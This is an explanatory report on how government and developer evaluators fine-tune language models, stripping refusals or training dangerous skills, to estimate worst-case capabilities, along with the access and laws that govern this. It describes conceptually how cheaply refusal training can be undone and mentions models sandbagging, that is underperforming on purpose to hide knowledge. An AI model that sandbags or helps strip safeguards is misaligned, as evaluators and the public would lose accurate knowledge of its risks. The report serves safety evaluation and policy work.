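# Fine-tuning a model's weights to estimate its worst-case capabilities: what government evaluators can do and what the results predict

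## Why evaluators alter a model before testing it

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished AI model, usually on far less data than its developer used originally. Companies do it to adapt general models to legal work or customer service, for example. Safety evaluators do it to estimate the worst that a model could help someone do if that person modified it. They train a copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests or gets better at a dangerous task, then test that copy. Most published work on this method comes from AI developers and academic groups. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models for dangerous abilities. For them, the results bear on questions such as how worried to be when a company plans to publish a model and how well a company should guard a model it keeps to itself.

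### What training puts into a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that applies them. The program converts text into numbers, combines them with the weights through multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every word or word fragment (a "token") that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Models of the same design differ almost entirely in their weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it.

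Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a body of text, which for recent models runs to trillions of tokens. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Weights that predict a chemistry textbook well have to encode a good deal of chemistry. At the end of this stage, the model can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers, then on feedback about its own answers, and often on long problems in mathematics or programming.

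In refusal training, which is part of post-training, the developer pairs harmful requests with polite refusals, or rewards the model for declining, until it reliably refuses such requests. This changes the model's responses much more than its knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers have a hard time removing it afterwards. There is reason to expect refusal training to leave that knowledge in place, because it adjusts the weights only enough to make a refusal the most likely reply and does not train the model to lose what it learned about, for example, chemistry.

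In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed how easily refusal training can be undone. They trained eight models from five organisations on 100 harmful questions with answers, using about an hour of one graphics processor's time. The models began to comply with harmful requests, even in categories of harm that the examples had left out, and kept their ordinary abilities. A hundred examples cannot teach a model a new field, so those answers must have drawn largely on knowledge already in the weights. The models were small and are now old, but the weakness remains. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* still described refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights.

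A model's capabilities and its tendency to reveal them are not completely separate. Post-training on hard problems adds skill, and some developers filter dangerous texts out of the pretraining data, which, unlike training a model to refuse, is meant to keep it from acquiring the knowledge at all.

### Kinds of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning repeats the pretraining procedure on a small set of chosen examples. Each example has a prompt *x* and a wanted answer *y*, and training lowers the quantity

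−Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

which adds up how improbable the model makes each token of the wanted answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. As the sum falls, the model becomes likelier to write that answer, and answers like it, in reply to similar prompts. Yang and colleagues worked this way. The method teaches by imitation, so the evaluator needs someone, or some other model, able to write the answers worth imitating. For a change of manner, such as answering where the model used to refuse, that is easy to arrange. For a task at the edge of human expertise it may be the whole difficulty.

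In reinforcement learning, the evaluator supplies tasks and a way to score attempts at them, but no written answers. The model makes many attempts, and the algorithm raises the probability of the steps that led to high scores and lowers the probability of the rest. The model can find methods this way that its trainers would not have thought to write down, so reinforcement learning is the natural choice for improving a skill. However, success has to be easy to check, and the model has to succeed occasionally from the start. If every attempt fails, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

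Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models, its researchers trained versions to be as dangerous as they could make them, an approach they call malicious fine-tuning (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave the model a web browser. For hacking, they trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

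Supervised training and reinforcement learning differ in where the lesson comes from. How many numbers the lesson changes is a separate choice, and either method can work on all of the weights or on very few. Changing all of them takes a great deal of memory, since the computer has to keep several extra values for every weight while it trains. A low-rank adapter avoids most of that cost. Weights come in large tables, and the trainer leaves such a table *W* as it is and adds to it the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*:

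*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A *B* with 8 columns and an *A* with 8 rows hold 65,536 in total, about 0.4% as many, and training adjusts only those. *A* and *B* cannot express every change that full training could, but Casper and colleagues list low-rank modifications among the changes that researchers have found to weaken a model's safety. Adapters lower the cost of fine-tuning for both evaluators and attackers.

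### What a test of the released version misses

A refusal and a wrong answer both score zero on a test of knowledge, so the score alone does not show whether a model lacks the knowledge or refused to give it. Suppose an evaluator gives two models the same 100 questions about dangerous pathogens, and each gets 7 right. The first refuses 90 questions and answers the other 10, while the second refuses none but knows very little. If both are then trained not to refuse, the first model's score rises to about 70, assuming the refused questions were no harder than the rest, and the second model's score stays at 7.

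Like refusals, too little elicitation tends to make a model look weaker than it is. Elicitation is evaluators' term for any effort to bring out the most that a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: better prompts, tools such as a command line, picking the best of many attempts, and programs that lead the model through a task step by step. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning goes further than these techniques because it changes the model itself. Casper and colleagues note that a small amount of fine-tuning, combined with longer reasoning, can raise a model's abilities well above those advertised. They call the difference a "capability overhang" and say that nobody understands it well for open-weight models.

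Ordinary tests can still be useful. When AISI measured the hacking skills of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, safeguards barely interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering, and AISI retried until it complied. For models like these, removing refusals first would have changed the scores little. AISI said its set-up probably underestimated the models' maximum ability slightly, because it had made no special effort at elicitation. The size of that underestimate is an expert's guess, since there was no specially trained copy for comparison.

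### Closed, open and stolen weights

How much an altered copy matters depends on who can get at the weights.

Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers exchange text with the model through an interface. Besides training the model to refuse harmful requests, the developer can filter requests and replies, watch for misuse, ban users, and repair or withdraw the model. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. An attacker using the interface faces all of these defences at once, so a test of the whole released system is a fair guide to what that attacker can get. Testing the altered model shows how much the defences are holding back. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through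 the interface without seeing the weights, and several of the published attacks that Casper and colleagues cite used such services.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and easily switch off the filters that the developer ships with it, and nobody can monitor or recall a private copy. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. There is fairly wide agreement that testing should account for such modifications. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls worst-case testing after adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step" for such releases, because tests that only send in text and read the output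 cannot assess what a modified model would do.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also argues for adjusting risk thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must add protections or hold a model back. The threshold for an open-weight model as released should be lower than for a closed model as deployed, because a well-resourced user can make up the difference by fine-tuning. This argument holds only if fine-tuning adds ability, and the amount it adds varies from model to model. Developers have been slow to measure it. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before the release.

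Someone who steals a closed model's weights has about the same technical control as someone who downloads an open-weight model. The company's filters and monitoring no longer apply, and the thief can remove the refusal training with the same methods. But an open-weight release reaches everyone, including people with no money and little skill, whereas a stolen copy may stay with a single group. A group able to rob a leading AI company can probably also afford to run and retrain the model. The stolen model is also likely to be more capable, since AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking skill. Fine-tuning a closed model is therefore useful for judging how much security its weights need, though it reveals little about what current customers could do with it.

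### The two government evaluators

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it to emphasise security risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The ministerial statement on the change, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), gives it a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

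CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Commerce Department. It too began as an AI Safety Institute, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as "recently renamed" in late October 2026. Its published model assessments use the older abbreviation, as does this report. CAISI leads the US government's unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The same article, from November 2026, reported that the center had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing its research. In July 2026 the US and British bodies issued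 a joint assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), shortly before that model's weights were due to become public.

### Four questions for a fine-tuned model

An evaluator who has a model's weights can use fine-tuning to answer four different questions. These questions require different training, and a result that answers one well can be useless for another.

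Evaluators test what a model can do without its refusals by training the refusals away, or obtaining a "helpful-only" version from the developer, and then repeating the tests. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, so the government may not need to do any training for this step. The rise in the score shows how much capability the refusals were hiding, but not what the model could do with further training.

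The second use of fine-tuning is to teach the model more. To find out what the model can be trained to do, the evaluator trains it for the dangerous task itself or for a safer stand-in, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Success is solid evidence, because the altered model exists and can do the task. Failure is harder to interpret, because the task may be beyond the model, or a team with more data, time or skill might have succeeded.

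A model can also score low on a test despite having the relevant knowledge. Its developer may have tried to train the knowledge out ("unlearning") but only suppressed it, or the model may be performing below its ability ("sandbagging"). Fine-tuning helps distinguish these cases from a real lack of knowledge. If a little training brings back far more knowledge than the training material contained, that knowledge was probably already in the weights. A model that has to learn everything from the material improves more slowly, and mostly on what the material covers.

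Finally, the evaluator can measure how much effort an attacker needs to undo the safeguards, expressed in examples, training steps, hours or money rather than as a test score. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so a developer can at most make the job laborious. They also warn that a large number of training steps may not be a large obstacle, since even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That price would deter almost nobody, and a state might easily afford a far higher one, so the evaluator has to specify which attacker the measurement applies to.

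## Deciding which attacker the test imitates

A model's worst-case capabilities depend on the resources of the attacker who retrains it. An attacker with no money can only use the model as it is, while one with unlimited money could keep training until little of the original model was left, or build a better one from scratch. A useful test assumes an attacker between these extremes, with a certain amount of money, computing power, data, skill, tools and time, which together make up the attacker budget. If evaluators don't choose a budget, the score usually reflects whatever resources they had used when their own time ran out.

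### Worst-case capability at a given budget

Call a complete recipe of training, prompting and tools a method, and let *S*(*m*) be the score that the model would average on a test after method *m*. The worst-case capability at budget *B* is the highest score that any affordable method can reach:

*C*(*B*) = max *S*(*m*), over every method *m* that costs no more than *B*.

A larger budget can never lower *C*, since the attacker can still use any method that costs less. But nobody can calculate *C*(*B*), because nobody can list every method. The evaluator tries some of them, perhaps in a dozen training runs, and keeps the best result. Its true score is a lower bound on *C*(*B*), because the evaluator has tried only some of the methods the budget allows. A dangerous score therefore shows what an attacker with that budget could reach, but a safe score doesn't rule out a dangerous result from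 a method the evaluator never tried.

The true worst case may be well above the bound. Casper and colleagues explain that even an ordinary fine-tuning attack can vary in its algorithm, number of steps and size of each adjustment, and that the choice of training examples makes a large difference. Trying every combination would be impractical, and researchers do not yet know which ones they can safely skip.

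Measurement error can push a measured score above the true one, which complicates the argument. Suppose an evaluator trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would get 50% of answers right in the long run, and tests each version on 100 questions. Chance moves a typical score by about 5 points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59%. The evaluator can avoid this inflation by picking the best version on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests using roughly 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, with a handful set apart for early experiments. The network is a group of ten governments and blocs, including the UK and the US.

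### Four attackers

CAISI's guidance on choosing an attacker is voluntary and still a draft. The center published it as *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or NIST AI 800-1, when it was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In early December 2026, NIST's list of the center's news included no final version. For chemical and biological weapons, the draft separates states from three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some funding, a person with a doctorate or similar experience, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. NIST has since drafted guidance on measuring uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than with their other resources, and asked for comments in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" stands for "super intelligence").

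For a fine-tuning test, the most important difference between attackers is how far they can change the model, so the four profiles below are based on it. The sums are illustrative round figures, not official guidance.

| Attacker | Spending on the model | People and data | What they do to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloader | Under $100, to run it | No machine-learning skill and no data | Nothing; they use a copy from which someone else has removed the refusals |
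| Small skilled group | Thousands of dollars | A few good programmers, public data | Remove refusals and train briefly, probably with low-rank adapters |
| Organisation | Millions of dollars | Machine-learning staff, experts who write new training data | Run reinforcement learning, build tools, compare many training runs |
| State with stolen closed weights | Tens of millions or more | Large teams, laboratories, secret data | Anything up to resuming the developer's own training |

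A downloader's budget understates the training they can get, because someone else may have paid for it. If a company spends a million dollars improving an open-weight model's biology and publishes the result, the downloader gets that training for free. OpenAI left this case out of its assumptions for gpt-oss. METR, an independent group that tests AI models and had earlier published its own evaluation protocol (METR 2024), noted the exclusion when it reviewed OpenAI's method, and gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then releases the weights. Testing a stripped copy that is already on the internet therefore measures what downloaders can do today, but not what they could do next year if someone publishes a more capable altered copy.

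Evaluators can hardly match the resources of a state that has stolen a closed model's weights. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. Those resources are enough to imitate the small group fully and the organisation approximately, but the evaluator has to extrapolate to estimate what a state could do. Government evaluators have the advantage of access to intelligence on real attackers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute proposed that agencies use such knowledge to give developers suitable threat profiles.

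### What a budget has to specify

Two attackers can spend the same amount of money very differently, so the total alone does not define a budget. One might put more of its computing budget into training the model, and the other into running it afterwards. Models usually do better when they can reason for longer, so a test that trains a model thoroughly but cuts its reasoning short will underestimate an attacker who divides the money sensibly. METR's protocol for testing whether models can carry out long tasks alone allows a computing budget for each task of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it.

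Data and expertise are harder to buy. AISI distinguishes the technical skill to apply elicitation methods from the subject knowledge needed to write good prompts and judge the answers. A programmer who knows no biology cannot tell a sound laboratory procedure from a plausible wrong one, or write good training examples. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether attackers would find training data hard to get, so it is uncertain how much protection this difficulty provides. An evaluator should therefore record where the data came from and whether the assumed attacker could have obtained it. Governments can overstate what an attacker could do by training on secret material that no small group has, or understate it by keeping to legal limits that an attacker would ignore.

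Tools can matter as much as training. In joint pilot studies by the U.S. and UK AI Safety Institutes, models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could run Python code and use bioinformatics software. Much bioinformatics software is free, so even a test that imitates the downloader should include it.

The number of attempts allowed can greatly change a test's result. If a model succeeds with probability *p* each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. An attacker benefits from repeated attempts only if failures use few resources and successes are easy to recognise. Both conditions often hold when an attacker can try out code on a private copy of the target's software. In a laboratory, a failed attempt may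 use up weeks of work and scarce materials, so a test of biological skill that counts the best of 50 answers may overstate what an attacker could do.

Evaluators fall furthest short on time. According to METR, when OpenAI invited outside reviews of its gpt-oss tests, it accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. People who download an open-weight model can work on it for years. Meanwhile, others will invent better training methods and tools, so *C*(*B*) rises with time even if *B* stays the same. The developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release, so it has to allow for this rise beforehand.

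METR suggests raising the measured score to account for a set number of months of further elicitation, and for the fine-tuning that others might do after an open release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute likewise suggests forecasting how performance will improve as tools get better. Evaluators should report these forecasts separately from test results, because the evidence for them is much weaker.

### Low budgets and high budgets

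The main argument for assuming a low budget is that far more people have a few hundred dollars than a few million. Evaluators can also run cheap tests on every new model, and outsiders can repeat them. A test that assumes a very high budget may not even distinguish between models. If ten million dollars of training would make almost any recent model dangerous, almost all of them would fail, and the result wouldn't help evaluators decide about a particular one. A group with that much money may also have other ways to get the help a model would give it, which affects how much risk the model adds.

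However, a low-budget test can miss the attackers who could do the most damage. Computing also gets cheaper, and a free program may do next year what needs a specialist this year. A dangerous score at a low budget applies to every attacker with more of each resource. A safe score at a low budget is no evidence about those attackers, but a safe score after an expensive search is at least fair evidence about weaker ones.

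The invented figures below show how the choice of attacker can reverse a comparison between two open-weight models, P and Q, on a 100-point test of a dangerous skill. Each entry is the best score the evaluator found by spending that amount or less. The government has decided to act at 60 points.

| Spending (invented) | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 22 | 38 |
| $1,000 | 35 | 42 |
| $10,000 | 51 | 45 |
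| $100,000 | 68 | 46 |

P looks 16 points safer than Q at $100 but 22 points worse at $100,000, where it also exceeds the threshold. P might be a large model with thorough refusal training. The first $100 removes some of its refusals, $1,000 removes the rest, and further spending builds on its broad knowledge of science. Q might be a small model that hardly refused anything to begin with and cannot learn much more.

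An evaluator who stopped at $10,000 would find both models below 60 and might approve both. The evaluator should hesitate, though, because the last tenfold increase in spending added 16 points to P's score and only 3 to Q's, and another gain of 16 would take P to 67. A curve of scores against spending is therefore much more useful than a single score. For an open-weight release, the curve should extend at least to the organisation's budget, because if the organisation published its improved P, anyone could download a model that scores 68.

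### Thresholds fixed in advance

If people choose a threshold after seeing the results, a developer who wants to release the model can nearly always find a reason to set it slightly higher. A complete threshold specifies the test and its version, the attacker budget and the required confidence, for example "below 60 on version 2 at $100,000, with 95% confidence". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice to preregister the whole study. Evaluators write down the planned experiments, draft the report and get both approved before they start working with the model.

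OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss fell short of this. Its Preparedness Framework (version 2), which sets out when the company must add safeguards, allows "holistic judgment" alongside test results. METR asked for clear criteria for the framework's "High" level of danger. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it registered them. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the model had come close to the thresholds or whether OpenAI had changed them.

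Judgement has some value because tests can be faulty. In the same project, an early version of ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, overestimated performance, and OpenAI had to correct it and rerun it on every model. Applying a rigid threshold to the faulty version would have led to the wrong conclusion. As a compromise, METR proposes updating thresholds regularly but showing each update to the public or to outside reviewers before it is used in any evaluation. This seems right because it lets developers repair a test but not adjust the limit to fit a particular model.

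The threshold should also be lower than the score at which the evaluator expects real danger. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls this buffer a "margin of safety" and suggests it could account for the extra time, resources and knowledge that attackers may have.

### When to stop

Evaluators need one rule for when to stop repeating a measurement and another for when to stop looking for better methods.

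METR uses confidence intervals for repeated measurements. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model answers 54 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 64%, so the evaluator cannot yet conclude that the model is below the threshold. With the same success rate on 400 questions, the interval would shrink to about 49–59%, just below the threshold. The evaluator either keeps testing until the whole interval is below the threshold or treats the model as above it.

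This rule needs a correction because each extra check is another chance to clear the model by luck. If the true score is exactly at the threshold, a single 95% interval will fall entirely below it about 2.5% of the time. An evaluator who checks after each of five equal batches, and stops the first time the interval is below the threshold, will wrongly clear the model about 7% of the time. Using a wider interval at each check keeps the overall error rate at the intended level.

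Knowing when to stop looking for better methods is harder. METR's criterion is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. Evaluators can look for signs of this by reading the failed attempts. If the model refused, misunderstood the format or had a broken tool, the search should continue, because those faults are easy to fix. A score that is still rising with more compute is another sign. METR asked OpenAI for plots of score against compute for biology and hacking, and OpenAI published them for one evaluation.

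A reasonable rule, written down before the work begins, would let the evaluator stop early only if the model has crossed the threshold and a fresh set of questions has confirmed it. Otherwise, the evaluator would spend the whole assumed budget, even after a run of failed ideas, since the failures may only mean that this team has run out of ideas.

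## What access each test needs and what governments have

An evaluator can only report the best result from the methods it tried, and its access to the model limits which methods it can try. With a closed model, the developer decides what the evaluator can change, on whose computers and for how long, so a reassuring score may reflect those restrictions more than the model's capabilities.

### Six levels of access

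*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into black-box, grey-box and white-box. With black-box access, evaluators send text and read the replies. With grey-box access, they also see some internals, such as the probability the model gives each token. White-box access lets them inspect everything and fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning tests need a slightly different scale, because a developer can hand over an altered model without showing anyone its internals.

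The lowest level on that scale is the ordinary customer interface. Refusals, filters and usage limits all apply, and Charnock and colleagues note that usage limits can leave evaluators with too few answers for reliable statistics.

A fine-tuning interface is the next level of access. The evaluator uploads examples, the developer's system trains a private copy of the model on them, and the evaluator sends questions to that copy. Developers choose which training methods to offer and can screen the examples. If the screening blocks a dangerous training set, the evaluator learns that the screening works, but not what a thief with the weights could do.

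The developer supplies a helpful-only version with its refusals already removed. Evaluators should ask exactly what the developer removed, because switching off the filters around a model leaves in place any refusals trained into its weights. The model may then still decline some questions.

At the fourth level, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model using the data, method and amount of computing that the evaluator specifies, then lets the evaluator test it through an interface. The evaluator has to trust that the developer did the work properly, but can partially check by planting an invented fact in the training data and asking the fine-tuned model about it. If the model answers correctly, it was trained on the data, although the developer may still have put little effort into the training.

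Supervised access removes most of that doubt. The evaluator's staff run their own training code on the developer's machines, while the developer logs what they do and stops them from copying the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe tools that support this, including secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that process data without exposing it. These tools are still too slow and awkward for routine use on large models, and current enclaves require all parties to be online at once.

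Finally, the evaluator can have its own copy of the weights. It can then run further experiments without anyone's permission, but it needs suitable hardware and software that can run the model.

Outside evaluators of closed models usually work near the bottom of this scale. According to Charnock and colleagues, they typically have black-box access for days rather than weeks. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run prepared tests on a helpful-only version, but hardly enough to write training data, train several copies and find out why the first ones failed.

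### The least access for each question

The table below gives the minimum access evaluators need for a useful answer to each of the four questions they can study with a fine-tuned model. These minimums are judgements, not an official standard.

| Question | Least access needed | What more access would add |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do without its refusals? | A helpful-only version | A check that no refusals remain |
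| What can the model be trained to do? | Fine-tuning by the developer to the evaluator's design | More attempts, and training data the developer may not see |
| Is knowledge missing or hidden? | Fine-tuning by the developer, with copies saved at several points | Measurements of the model's internal activity |
| How much tampering does a safeguard survive? | Supervised access on the developer's machines | Unlimited time, and attacks the developer would not allow |

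A helpful-only version is nearly enough to answer the first question, which is what the model will tell a user once it stops refusing. To tell whether knowledge is missing or hidden, the evaluator has to measure how fast it appears during training. That requires scores after, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, which a single finished copy would not provide.

Testing a safeguard requires the most access. One successful attack is enough to defeat it, so the evaluator has to try many kinds of attack, including changes to the training algorithm, and adjust each attempt based on the last. If the evaluator had to go through the developer's engineers for every attempt, a search that takes an attacker an afternoon could take a month.

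### Whether governments should hold closed weights

The main argument for giving a government evaluator the weights is independence. A developer that hosts the tests can see which abilities worry the government, refuse an experiment, and end the work when its release date arrives. The developer also has a commercial interest in a low score. With its own copy, the evaluator can repeat a test a year later on exactly the same model, even after the developer has withdrawn or updated the public version.

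An evaluator that holds the weights can also try methods invented after the agreement was made. Fine-tuning research moves fast, so an agreement that lists permitted methods will miss new ones. Governments have another reason to hold the weights, which private evaluators lack. If the best training data for a weapons test is secret, officials may be unable to put it on a company's computers, and moving the model to the data may be the only way to run the test.

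The main argument against giving a government its own copy of the weights is that they could be stolen from one more place. If the developer and the government each had a 2% chance per year of losing the weights, independently of each other, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be about 4%. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists model theft, accidental exposure and compromised credentials among seven security risks of letting outsiders test closed models. The project, which Google supported, covered only private evaluators, but a government's copy would face the same risks and might attract more capable thieves.

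Evaluators can also learn much about a model's worst-case capabilities without possessing its weights. A helpful-only version shows most of what refusals conceal, and supervised access allows nearly any training method that possessing the weights would. The developer's help can improve the test, because its engineers already know how to train that model and a government team would have to learn. If an independent evaluator trained the model poorly, the results would understate what an attacker could achieve.

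Supervised access seems the better default for closed models, provided that the evaluator can bring its own data and code, keep its own records and stay for weeks. Lending the government a copy of the weights is worth the extra risk when the data are secret, or when the developer has refused a test that the government considers necessary. The argument for lending a copy would be much stronger if the government laboratory protected weights better than the company does, because the copy would then add little to the risk of theft.

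### The legal position in December 2026

In the United States, access depends on voluntary agreements with companies. In May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, bringing the total to five companies, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so CAISI often has at least part of the third level of access. The announcement contains nothing about weights or fine-tuning.

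Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed a description of the new agreements from its website in May without explanation. It also notes that neither the companies nor the rest of the government is legally required to act on CAISI's findings. Britain's AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, though Transformer considers it more influential within its own government.

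The US government has informal leverage over AI companies. Transformer reports that the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, with CAISI only marginally involved. A company that fears such a decision may give government testers more access than its agreement requires.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly avoids creating a mandatory licence, and it neither defines access nor mentions weights. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which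 models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability, so a model whose only dangerous skill was in biology could fall outside the framework.

The framework met its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose the contents or who had seen them, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether it provided for fine-tuning. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, and proposed that federally funded research centres with secure facilities assess the standard independently.

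In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a commitment with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation.

Two bills in Congress would make some access compulsory. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, comes closest to giving a government evaluator possession of the weights. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to provide whatever materials the programme needed, and the Energy Secretary could request "model weights or other adjustable parameters". Nobody could deploy such a system or release it openly without complying, and the fine would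 be at least $1 million a day. The bill does not mention fine-tuning by the government, but it calls for adversarial testing by teams as expert as sophisticated malicious actors, and fine-tuning would be an obvious part of that. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give access to private organisations instead. The Commerce Department would license independent verifiers, and the very largest developers would have to hire one. Under section 5(e), the developer must give its verifier timely access to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The developer may impose security rules that are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.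 The verifier must report any material limit on its access. Section 5(e) does not mention weights, although the bill defines the term and uses it elsewhere. A verifier could argue that "systems" includes weights, and the developer could reply that the verifier reasonably needs only supervised access.

Under the bill, the government would receive the verifier's reports and could order an extra assessment after a substantial change to how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier, so a smaller company could release a strong open-weight model without giving a verifier access.

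Representatives Obernolte and Franklin proposed the act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, one congressman was still pressing for a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). None of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027.

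A narrower bill would establish CAISI in law. The House Science Committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill would let CAISI continue roughly its present work with more stability and a little more money. It would therefore do little to improve access to weights.

The European Union can compel companies to provide access. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate Europe-wide risks. The Commission can request access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the timetable in the 2024 act, this power took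 effect on 2 August 2026. The article mentions source code but not weights, so a company could dispute whether it has to permit fine-tuning.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for such models also promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. They match black-box access to the code's phrase "best practice", grey-box access to "the state of the art", and white-box access, the only level with full freedom to fine-tune, to "more innovative" processes. If they are right, a signatory can meet the ordinary standard without letting evaluators retrain the model.

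### What governments have published on open-weight models

Governments can fine-tune an open-weight model without needing an agreement or a law, because they can download it. But the published assessments below do not report any fine-tuning.

| Evaluation | Tests | Open-weight result | Closed-model result | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | CVE-Bench | 50.5% | GPT-5: 65.6% | None reported |
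| | Cybench | 40.0% | GPT-5: 73.5% | |
| AISI on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 is 4 months older | None reported; no specific elicitation |
| | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 is nearly 7 months older | |
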